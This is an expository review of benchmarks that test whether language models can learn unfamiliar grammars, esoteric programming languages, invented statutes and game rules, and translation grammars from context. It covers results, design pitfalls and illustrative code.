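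A program can check a string by starting with short pieces and combining them. In *aabb*, the middle *ab* can come from *S*. Adding the last *b* gives *abb*, which can come from *T*, and adding the first *a* gives the whole string, which can come from *S*. The string therefore belongs to the language. With standard methods, the work grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length:

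work ∝ G × ℓ³

A string of 50 symbols therefore takes about 125 times as much work as a string of 10.

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) used random grammars to test whether models could do this checking. Their generator sets a target number of symbols and rules, draws the rules at random, and removes any that can never contribute to a finished string. They made 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two. For each grammar, they aimed for ten strings in the language and ten outside it at every length from 1 to 50. Models received the whole grammar and one string, with no examples, and had to answer yes or no.

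OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. The other five models scored between 48% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but accuracy fell steeply as the number of rules grew, and all of them were at or below chance as the number approached 500. Accuracy also dropped sharply once strings reached between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

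The models could describe a correct method. GPT-4.1 mini tried all the ways of splitting a five-symbol string and found the right derivation. As strings got longer, the GPT-4.1 models increasingly stopped applying the rules and judged whether a string looked plausible. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that was not in the grammar and whose presence would have been a reason to reject the string. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly every 50-symbol string, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings at all lengths. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for strings that belong to the language and strings that do not, because a model that accepts every string gets all the ones that belong right.

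OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues measured how much reasoning the models produced. A model that follows the rules should write far more for longer strings. Instead, the amount peaked early, at around a tenth of the allowed length, and then fell, as it did for the GPT-4.1 models. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". The drop is only indirect evidence of guessing, but accuracy also fell, so the models had probably not found a more efficient method.

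Fine-tuning two small Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers did not significantly change their low scores, so misunderstanding the question was probably not the cause. A correct answer does not show that a model invented its method, because only the particular grammar is new, and pretraining data contains plenty of material on checking strings against grammars.

All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current ones can probably manage more. Experimenters can make the test harder by adding rules or by making the wrong strings less obvious. Petty and colleagues built their wrong strings from random symbols, but their code can also make them by slightly changing correct ones. Neither change would help much if a model could run programs, because it could write a checker in Python instead of applying the grammar itself.

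### The same problems in obscure programming languages

Experiments with unfamiliar programming languages show how much difference this kind of help makes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five esoteric languages, which programmers design as jokes or puzzles and rarely use for real work. The five include Befunge-98, whose programs run in different directions across a grid; Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays; and Unlambda, which builds everything from a few basic functions.

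The fifth, Brainfuck, has only eight commands and works on a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, `+` and `-` change the current cell by 1, and square brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is 0. The remaining two commands read and print characters. This fragment adds the current cell to the next one:

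```
[->+<]
```

If the cells hold 3 and 4, the loop runs three times and leaves 0 and 7.

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program had to pass six tests to count. The best of the five models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, given documentation and one attempt, no model solved more than 6.2%. Adding three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 11.2% in Befunge-98, when it could see the results of running its code and revise the code up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest level or any problem in Whitespace.

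Examples can help more when a language is closer to one the model knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, including Pyth, and found that models could write some correct code from documentation and a few examples. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to Pyth's closeness to Python.

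The errors also differed between languages. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually followed the syntax but often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs failed before they started running. For example, its Whitespace answers contained visible text even when the instructions forbade it.

### Agents that wrote Python instead

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and keep their work from one problem to the next. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The table shows the percentage of the 80 problems that each agent solved.

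| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

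The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the agents did it without being told to. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, but its fourth, which had to add two whole numbers, failed. It then built a set of Python tools and used them to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed.

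A much simplified version of such a generator looks like this:

```
code = ""
position = 0

def go(cell):
    global code, position
    step = cell - position
    code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
    position = cell

def add_into(source, target):
    global code
    go(source); code += "[-"
    go(target); code += "+"
    go(source); code += "]"
```

Calling `add_into(0, 1)` produces `[->+<]`. Calling `add_into(0, 5)` produces the same loop with five moves in each direction. The agent has to understand Brainfuck well enough to write these functions correctly, but then Python keeps track of the position. The agent can build larger operations out of smaller ones and work on the problem in a familiar language.

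GPT-5.4 appears in both studies, so its Brainfuck results show how much each kind of help may have contributed:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Make one attempt from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise its code up to five times after seeing the results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent and generate Brainfuck with Python | 79 |

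Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 when it was banned from using generators and had to write Brainfuck directly. That drop may overstate the value of generators, because the ban also removed the agents' command line. GPT-5.4 still solved far more problems under the ban than in the first study, so generators cannot explain the whole improvement. Unlimited testing and reuse of earlier work probably helped too.

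The generator could also be written in languages other than Python. With JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63. With Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 79 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.

The weaker agents gained little from being told about the method. With written advice to build a generator, drawn from Claude Opus 4.6's work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 mini solved 8, up from 5. When they also received a small library of working Python functions, which contained no solutions to the problems, they solved 64 and 53 respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

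The first study's scores of 0–11% therefore measure how well a model can write a program in an awkward notation with little chance to test it, not the most the models could do in these languages. The agents' scores measure a different ability, because an agent with Python needs to learn only enough of the new language to translate into it. To find out whether a model can work within an unfamiliar system, an experimenter should restrict the model's tools, or at least read its files to see where it did the work. For a coding agent that will have tools in real use, the unrestricted score is more useful.

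### Whether these languages are hard for anyone

Most people who write Python every day would also struggle with Brainfuck. But Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone cannot explain the low scores, since models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and write well in less common languages such as Rust. They put more weight on the lack of training data. They count 684,596 public repositories labelled as Python on GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

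Without scores from people who had studied the same documentation, it is hard to say how much of the gap is peculiar to models. The perfect scores in Python show that the problems are easy to solve in Python, but one line of Python can become thousands of commands in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra point out that all five languages can express any computation, which guarantees that a solution exists but not that anyone could easily write it.

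The amount of training data alone also doesn't explain the agents' results well. Brainfuck has the most repositories of the four languages in the second study, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents. Whitespace has far fewer, yet it was the easiest for all six, tied with another language for GPT-5.4. Repository counts are only a rough guide to training data, but once agents had tools, the amount of bookkeeping a language requires seems to have mattered more than its rarity.

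Sharma and Chopra accept that a firm answer would need a small invented language whose complexity stays fixed while the amount of training on it varies. A simpler option is to keep the programs the same and change only their symbols, as PLSemanticsBench does. An invented language would also avoid the problem that the manuals and many sample programs for Brainfuck and the other languages are public. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were new to the agents.

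### Python with its words replaced

RosettaBench, presented in *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (2026), is one person's project that keeps Python's structure but replaces its vocabulary. It uses 150 problems from AtCoder, a website for programming contests. For each problem, a program invents new words for 196 parts of Python, so *if* might become *vraith* and *print* *kroumspor*. The model sees six examples in both Python and the new language, and must write its solution in the new language. Another program translates the solution back into Python and runs it against the tests.

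All 16 models did worse than in ordinary Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell the least, from 95% to 88%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview fell the most, from 80% to 8.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 91% to 40.7%. The exact drops are a little uncertain because the Python scores, all whole percentages, must be either rounded or based on a different number of problems (95% of 150 would be 142.5).

For 14 of the models, the most common failure was using an original Python word. RosettaBench treats this as a sign that the model fell back on memory instead of learning. That reading is fair only if the examples contained the new word, because the new words are arbitrary and a model cannot work out one it has never seen. Even if each of the six examples introduced ten new words, 136 of the 196 would remain unknown.

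One problem required converting lowercase letters to uppercase. The examples included the new word for Python's `.lower()`, which does the reverse, but not the one for `.upper()`. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview resourcefully combined `.lower()` with a table that matched lowercase letters to capitals. All the other models made up a word for `.upper()`. They should have noticed that they were guessing, but they failed at working around a missing word rather than at learning one from the examples.

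The project could separate the two by checking which words each example set contains and counting reversions only for those words. It could also give the model the full list of 196 replacements, so that no failure to use the right word could be due to the model not having seen it. The model should not have tools in that case, because it could write the solution in Python and replace the words with a short script.

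## Writing fictional rule systems

An experimenter can invent laws, game rules or procedures and state them in ordinary English, whereas replacing Python's keywords changes only the words. The prompt needs no glossary, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a wrong answer, though the words' usual associations still can.

### A small statute

Consider the law on lost property in an imaginary town:

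1. A lost object belongs to the person who finds it.
2. As an exception, if someone finds a lost object in the harbour, it belongs to the harbour master.
3. As another exception, if someone finds a lost object at night, it belongs to whoever lives nearest to the spot.
4. If sections 2 and 3 both apply, section 3 prevails.

Under most real legal systems, people who lose something still own it. Suppose Mara loses a ring in the harbour, and Tomas finds it there at night. The nearest house is Ilse's. The answer depends on which rules the model uses:

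| Rules the model uses | Owner of the ring |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Mara |
| Section 1 only | Tomas |
| Sections 1 and 2 | The harbour master |
| The whole statute | Ilse |

A wrong answer therefore suggests what the model left out.

Now suppose Mara drops the ring in the street outside her own house, and Tomas finds it there at night. The ring belongs to Mara both under section 3, because she lives nearest, and under ordinary law, because she never stopped owning it. A model that had never seen the statute would get this case right, so it is a poor test of whether a model can apply section 3.

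Feng shows in *GT-FENG* (2026) that when several rules give the same value, the answer alone is not enough to identify which rule a model used. Wrong answers can be ambiguous too. Feng studied two models' answers about the state-by-state income limits for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. More than half of the stable wrong answers matched two or more documented sources once the comparison included the relevant state's records.

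A short program can decide every case under the town's law:

```
def new_owner(case):
    if case.night:
        return case.nearest_resident
    if case.harbour:
        return "harbour master"
    return case.finder
```

The program checks for night first because section 4 gives section 3 priority over section 2. It can also draw cases at random and discard any in which the new owner is the person who lost the object. Li and colleagues built the same safeguard into FakeContext-Bench.

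Section 4 needs its own test because it matters only when someone finds an object in the harbour at night, and even then a model that overlooks it may choose section 3 by luck. The experimenter can write a second version of the statute in which section 2 prevails, so that the ring goes to the harbour master instead of Ilse. A model that gets both versions right in many such cases is almost certainly using section 4.

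The statute also has gaps. It does not define night or cover the case where two houses are equally near. A model would reasonably fill such gaps from ordinary law, so the experimenter should close them or avoid cases that depend on them. The prompt should also state that the town has no other law on lost property.

*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can apply a policy supplied in the prompt, includes a useful checklist for rules that contain invented terms. The text should define each term where it first appears and never use two names for the same thing. A reader with no expertise should be able to apply every rule from the text alone. Each fictional rule should also keep the conditions, exceptions and outcomes of the conventional rule it replaces. Researchers can then compare the two wordings directly, but a model that recognises the original rule can still rely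 on it, just as it can use English grammar in a relexified language.

### A new rule that changes less than it seems to

Games need the same check, because a new rule can leave the best move unchanged. In one well-known game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. This strategy still works if the experimenter adds that players may not take the number their opponent has just taken, and that a player who cannot move loses.

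Whenever the ordinary strategy offers a winning first move, that move still wins after this change, even though the change looks major. With ten stones, for example, a player can take two and leave eight in either game. A question about that first move would therefore not test whether a model had applied the new rule.

A better question starts in the middle of the game. The opponent has just taken one stone and left five. In the ordinary game, the player takes one, leaves four and wins. The new rule forbids that move, so the position is lost. If the player takes two, the opponent takes the remaining three, and if the player takes three, the opponent takes the remaining two.

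A program can find such positions by trying every move:

```
def can_win(stones, last):
    return any(not can_win(stones - k, k)
               for k in (1, 2, 3)
               if k != last and k <= stones)
```

Here `can_win(5, 1)` is false. Removing the condition `k != last` gives the ordinary game, in which the same position is a win.

### CL-bench

Procedures are harder for a program to mark because there are often several correct ways to carry one out. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University built CL-bench to test how well models learn from supplied documents, and it uses written criteria instead. In one task, the model reads the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to fly hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that is not in the manual. Gemini 3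 Pro correctly refused to call it, but its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and failed the task.

The benchmark has 500 contexts, meaning sets of teaching material, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They obtained new knowledge in three ways:

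- They invented it, for example by writing the legal system of a fictional country.
- They altered real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions.
- They used obscure or very recent material, such as manuals for new products.

Tests based on recent material go out of date fastest, because a manual that was new in early 2026 may be in the training data of later models.

As a control, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved 0.9% of these tasks. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the others solved between 13.2% and 18.1%.

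The table shows the results by type of task:

| Type of task | Contexts | Tasks | Average input, tokens | GPT-5.1, % solved | Average of ten models, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using specialist knowledge | 190 | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3 | 18 |
| Applying a system of rules | 140 | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7 | 17 |
| Carrying out a procedure | 100 | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8 | 19 |
| Finding laws in data, or working in a simulation | 70 | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1 | 12 |

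Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer laws from data than to apply rules they are given, but their detailed results make this less certain. When models had to infer a law from experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both well above their overall scores. Observational data and simulations lowered the average. Inputs in this category were also the longest, and scores fell as contexts got longer in every category of model tested. For most models, the share of tasks solved dropped from roughly 25–35% with contexts under 4,000 tokens to 5–10% with contexts over 32,000.

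Models did comparatively well on documents that resemble the lost property statute. All ten solved more than 29% of the tasks based on legal and regulatory texts, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which involves weighing evidence and identifying the relevant parties. The gap was more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max.

Across the ten models, 55–66% of failed answers ignored relevant material in the context and 60–66% misused it. Format errors appeared in 33–46%, and refusals in no more than 3.3%. One answer can contain several kinds of error, so these figures do not show how many failed on format alone.

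Newer models have made only modest progress. In September 2026, the AllSpark Team reported in *Learning to Learn from Context* that Hy4-preview solved 27.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 27.0% and Qwen3.8 23.9%. The team ran these tests itself and included no recent models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the best current models may well score higher.

### One missed criterion fails the task

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark, describes it as measuring "learning from context rather than recall of memorized facts". But it also measures whether an answer is complete in every detail. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet them all. A model that met each one independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks:

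0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

Some of the criteria have little to do with learning. In one task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. It failed because it did not justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position data.

Marking errors add up in the same way. GPT-5.1 judges whether answers meet the criteria, and human annotators who checked 100 of its judgments found it more than 90% accurate. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria an answer met, and these errors were independent, about 15% of perfect answers would fail.

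However, the 92% model is only an illustration. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria and solved 22.55% of the tasks at a medium reasoning setting. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved only about 1%:

0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01

Its missed criteria must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, with none in others. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of all failures, missed a single criterion, although Zhong and colleagues call most of the failures near misses. Their figures imply that a failed answer missed around five criteria on average. Allowing one mistake per task would raise the score from about 23% to 37%, still leaving most tasks unsolved.

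A model that solves 0.9% of tasks without the material and 23.7% with it is clearly using the material, so these results do not support the claim that models cannot learn from context. The low score shows that models seldom use everything they need and present it exactly as required. The 76% figure does not measure how much GPT-5.1 learned, because a model can meet some criteria, such as those about tone or layout, without the context. Running the no-context control on individual criteria would show how many. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how many of these tasks a careful human reader would solve.

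### Listing the requirements first

Zhong and colleagues suspected that models often overlook requirements that are in the context but not the question. They classified 55.4% of the criteria as local specifications, such as required labels, step order or the handling of special cases. Another 22.6% concerned content, and the rest were ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the context or task.

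In their method, the model lists the requirements it finds in the context, writes an answer, checks the answer against the list and fixes any failures. It never sees the official criteria. The method raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.14% to 19.42%. An older model with a list of requirements did slightly better than Hy4-preview without one.

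Several comparisons suggest that the list itself matters:

| What GPT-5.1 did | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 22.55 |
| Listed the requirements, then answered | 26.09 |
| Answered from a list made for a different task | 19.80 |
| Criticised its answer without a list | 22.67 |
| Answered first, then listed, checked and repaired | 23.67 |
| Used the full method without sample lists | 26.67 |
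| Used the full method | 28.14 |

The sample lists came from other tasks and showed the model what a good list looks like. They may also have given it a general idea of what scores well on the benchmark, but most of the gain remained without them.

Specifications do not seem to be harder than content. When GPT-5.1 answered directly, it met 76.7% of the specification criteria and 73.4% of the content criteria. Specifications account for more failures largely because there are more of them. Finding the requirements is only part of the problem. When GPT-5.1 used the full method, its own list covered 83% of the criteria it still failed.

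A similar method helped newer models on CL-bench Life, a sister benchmark that uses everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs instead of fictional rules. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5 in *Ask Before You Answer*. On average, the models solved 14.6% of the tasks when they answered directly, and 21.0% when they drew up a checklist and questions about the material before answering, then checked their answers. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models used chess notation when answering directly. They presumably could have avoided notation, but failed to apply the user's earlier remark when the question did not repeat it.

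An experimenter testing whether a model has learned a rule should therefore score the ruling separately from its presentation. For the lost property statute, the answer can be a single name.

### Rules with short answers

For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote 125 rules by hand, 25 in each of five categories, with ten questions for each rule. They wanted the rules to be independent of what models already knew, although general knowledge could still help with the reasoning. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the correct one, treating equivalent mathematical expressions as equal.

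The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2024:

| Category | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematical operations | 88.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| New rules of logic | 63.2 | 67.2 | 52.4 |
| Ciphers | 82.8 | 33.2 | 42.8 |
| Puzzles | 36.8 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Fictional worlds | 92.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Overall | 72.9 | 59.0 | 58.0 |

These models scored far higher on KOR-Bench than much newer ones do on CL-bench, but the gap is due more to differences between the tests than between the models. KOR-Bench's rules are shorter, and each question needs only one final answer. Scores within KOR-Bench also depend heavily on what a model must do with a rule. Solving puzzles, which often requires a long search, was much harder than applying a new mathematical symbol.

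For questions about fictional worlds, Ma and colleagues also counted answers that would be right in real life. These made up 13 of o1-preview's 250 answers (5.2%) and most of its 18 errors. Some of these matches could be chance, because the questions were multiple choice.

High scores in this category are weaker evidence of learning than they appear, because Ma and colleagues based the worlds on 25 existing films, games, and anime and television series that a model may already know. Comparing answers with real life does not detect this, because a model that remembers the film will give the fictional answer. Ma and colleagues report that models often struggled in a control that gave them the questions without the rules. Experimenters who borrow fictional worlds should either check the results of such a control separately for each world or change the worlds' rules.

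### Experts or generators

CL-bench took roughly 10,000 hours of expert work, at 20 hours per context. Generators can produce far more material, but they differ in how realistic that material is and how certain the answers are.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) introduces RuleWorld, a generated benchmark with 4.94 million rules and 3.37 million questions. The rules are designed to defy common sense (entering a forest sets an entity on fire, for example) and never conflict with one another. Each is written in both English and formal logic, so the answers follow from the rules without interpretation. But a set of rules without conflicts cannot test whether a model can decide which rule prevails. Real laws do conflict, and deciding which section prevails accounts for much of the difficulty in the lost property statute.

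A language model can also invent the rules. In *A2RBench* (2026), a model describes a new reversible transformation in English and then writes it as a Python program, which computes the answers. If the program doesn't match the English description, it will consistently mark correct answers wrong. The same could happen with the lost property program if its first two checks were in the wrong order. To catch such errors, someone who has not seen the program should decide a sample of cases from the English text, and the experimenter should investigate every case where that person's answer differs from the program's.

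The AllSpark Team found that documents written entirely by models tended to be simple and alike, and that training on them helped little. They instead had a model rewrite 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and game manuals, by changing names and numbers, renumbering sections and reordering lists. Without seeing the document, one model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly before the rewriting but scored almost zero afterwards.

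For each question, they compared answers written with and without the document. They kept a question only if the answer met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed on the first attempt. Training on the resulting 9,625 examples raised a 35-billion-parameter model's CL-bench score from 13.7% to 24.6%. Some of this gain may come from practice with CL-bench's style of task, because the team followed its categories and used similar criteria.

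Rewriting keeps the realism of the original documents with little effort, but it has two weaknesses as a test of learning. A court opinion with new names and numbers still follows ordinary legal reasoning, which a model may already know well. The reference answers are also less certain than those a program computes, because models write and apply the criteria.

Expert-written documents are worth producing when the aim is to predict how a model will handle real manuals or regulations. A short statute paired with a program is usually better for testing whether a model can learn a rule at all. An expert can spend a day making the statute plausible and closing its gaps, and the program can then produce thousands of cases with known answers.

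## Teaching the system by description, examples, interaction or fine-tuning

The experimenter teaches the lost property statute by description, giving the model the rules to read and apply. The experimenter could instead show the model decided cases, tell it which of its proposed rulings are right, or fine-tune it on thousands of rulings. The same correct answer can be evidence of different abilities, depending on which method was used.

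The table uses the plural ending *-k* from the twelve-word language. In each case, the model has to give the word for birds, *nulkek*, after learning that *nulke* means bird.

| Route | What the model gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Add *-k* to a noun to make it plural" | Apply a stated rule |
| Examples | *temlu* child, *temluk* children, *vakpi* dog, *vakpik* dogs | Infer the rule |
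| Interaction | A partner that accepts or rejects each attempt | Decide what to try, and learn from the replies |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of training sentences, with no teaching material in the final prompt | Store the rule in its weights and use it later |

Real teaching material often combines these methods. A grammar book contains both explanations and translated sentences, and a coding agent reads documentation and runs tests. When a model succeeds, the experimenter has to find out which part of the material it used.

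### Stated rules and example sentences

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, separated the explanations in a grammar book from its examples. They adapted Wikipedia's descriptions of French and Latin grammar and encrypted all the French and Latin in them, replacing some letters with single letters and others with pairs. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own key and therefore its own language. The key stayed the same within a language, so its endings stayed regular. For some languages they also wrote the French backwards letter by letter, which turned endings into prefixes and reversed the word order.

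In one of these languages, *jeugzorc* means "horse" and the usual plural ending is *-çà*. Nouns in *-orc* normally change to *-orvàt* instead, so the correct plural is *jeugzorvàt*, just as French *cheval* becomes *chevaux*. A model that adds the usual ending gets *jeugzorcçà*, which is like writing "chevals" in French.

GPT-4o-mini translated short phrases and sentences using three kinds of prompt. The first contained only dictionary entries for the words the model needed. The second also included the translated examples from the relevant grammar excerpts, and the third included the full excerpts, with explanations as well as examples. The table shows the percentage of correct translations from English when the model reasoned step by step. The last column shows the results with full excerpts after fine-tuning.

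| What the translation required | Dictionary only | With examples | With full excerpts | Full excerpts, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural masculine nouns and adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural feminine nouns and adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| French verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb forms and plural nouns | 0 | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Plural nouns and past participle agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
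| Latin nouns and verbs, four sets | 0 | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0–3 |

Before fine-tuning, the explanations raised the score on plural nouns from 15% to 66%, so the model was using them. But accuracy fell quickly as the grammar got harder. Feminine adjectives need an extra step because the dictionary lists only the masculine form, and that step seems to explain most of the fall from 31% to 3%.

Part of the decline occurs because, as in CL-bench, a single error can make the whole answer wrong. A model that gets plural nouns right 66% of the time and verb forms right 20% of the time would get both right about 13% of the time if its errors were independent. GPT-4o-mini got both right 8% of the time.

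A model that recognised French under the cipher could have used its knowledge of French grammar, but GPT-4o-mini scored zero when given only the dictionary, which is good evidence that it did not. Marmonier and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not decipher the languages, though they warn that later models might.

An earlier experiment with a real language had seemed to show that models can learn from a grammar book. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test around Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the test's materials include a comprehensive grammar, a word list and 375 translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could use such materials to translate, but they did not test the book's explanations separately from its example sentences.

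In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) divided the book into its examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and everything else. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores on chrF++, the measure of shared letters and words that ConlangBench also used.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
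| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book beat the examples by 3.6 points in translation into Kalamang. But the examples scored 33.7 once the researchers laid them out more clearly with word-by-word translations. This left a gap of only 0.7 points that the explanations could account for. The explanations alone did much better than an empty prompt, but they also mention many Kalamang words, and a bare word list did better still. Across all the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the models could use grammatical explanations for translation.

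Differences between the two tests help explain why their result seems to conflict with Marmonier and colleagues'. In the Kalamang test, a model doesn't know a word unless the prompt contains it, and a translation with the right words but wrong endings still scores well. Marmonier and colleagues supplied the words in every condition and required the right endings, so grammar explanations could raise scores much more in their test. They also gave the model short, relevant excerpts instead of a whole book. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model learned a rule should do the same, and score the part of the answer that depends on the rule.

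Later work suggests that models also have trouble working out how stated rules apply to a particular sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested translation into English from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. Both of their prompts contained a dictionary and the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. One listed the rules, while the other arranged them into steps that showed which words belonged together and left blanks for the meaning of each phrase. On Chintang, the steps raised one small model's score by 11.9 points on chrF, a similar measure of shared letters. Gains on Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model did not benefit consistently.

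The steps came from existing grammatical annotations of the same sentences, so the model did not have to work out the sentences' structure. A good translation in this condition shows that the model can follow an analysis, but not that it could have produced one from the grammar.

Formal languages allow a cleaner version of the test. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models a grammar that defines two artificial languages in parallel and asked them to translate from one into the other. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences got longer. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving one untranslated, so a model can fail on vocabulary even when the prompt contains every rule.

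### Training a model to use descriptions

Fine-tuning can store a particular language in a model's weights or teach the model to make better use of descriptions of other languages. Marmonier and colleagues tried the second approach by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 5,000 examples, most of which worked through grammar excerpts step by step. The examples used French and reversed French under constantly changing keys, so memorising words would not help.

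Accuracy on French past participle agreement rose from 0% to 90%. The model still got only 7% of plural nouns right when the prompt gave examples without explanations, so it had not simply learned to reconstruct French. But it did not improve on the Latin-based languages, which the researchers had left out of the training. Its translation from those languages into English fell from about 10% correct to 1%.

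The order of training mattered too. A model trained on every topic up to verbs with nouns and adjectives scored 0% on participle agreement, while another trained only on the most complex combinations got 92% of simple plurals right. The models had apparently learned to apply descriptions of French-like grammar, but had learned much less about applying descriptions in general.

The training method may be part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference translations, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own translations and is rewarded for those closest to the reference. Both methods used prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages. The table gives chrF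 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for a small Qwen3 model.

| Training | Romansh varieties in the training data | Other Romansh varieties | Five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best on the languages in the training data and their close relatives, but it halved the score on unrelated languages. If the experimenters had tested only other varieties of Romansh, fine-tuning would have seemed the better way to teach the skill.

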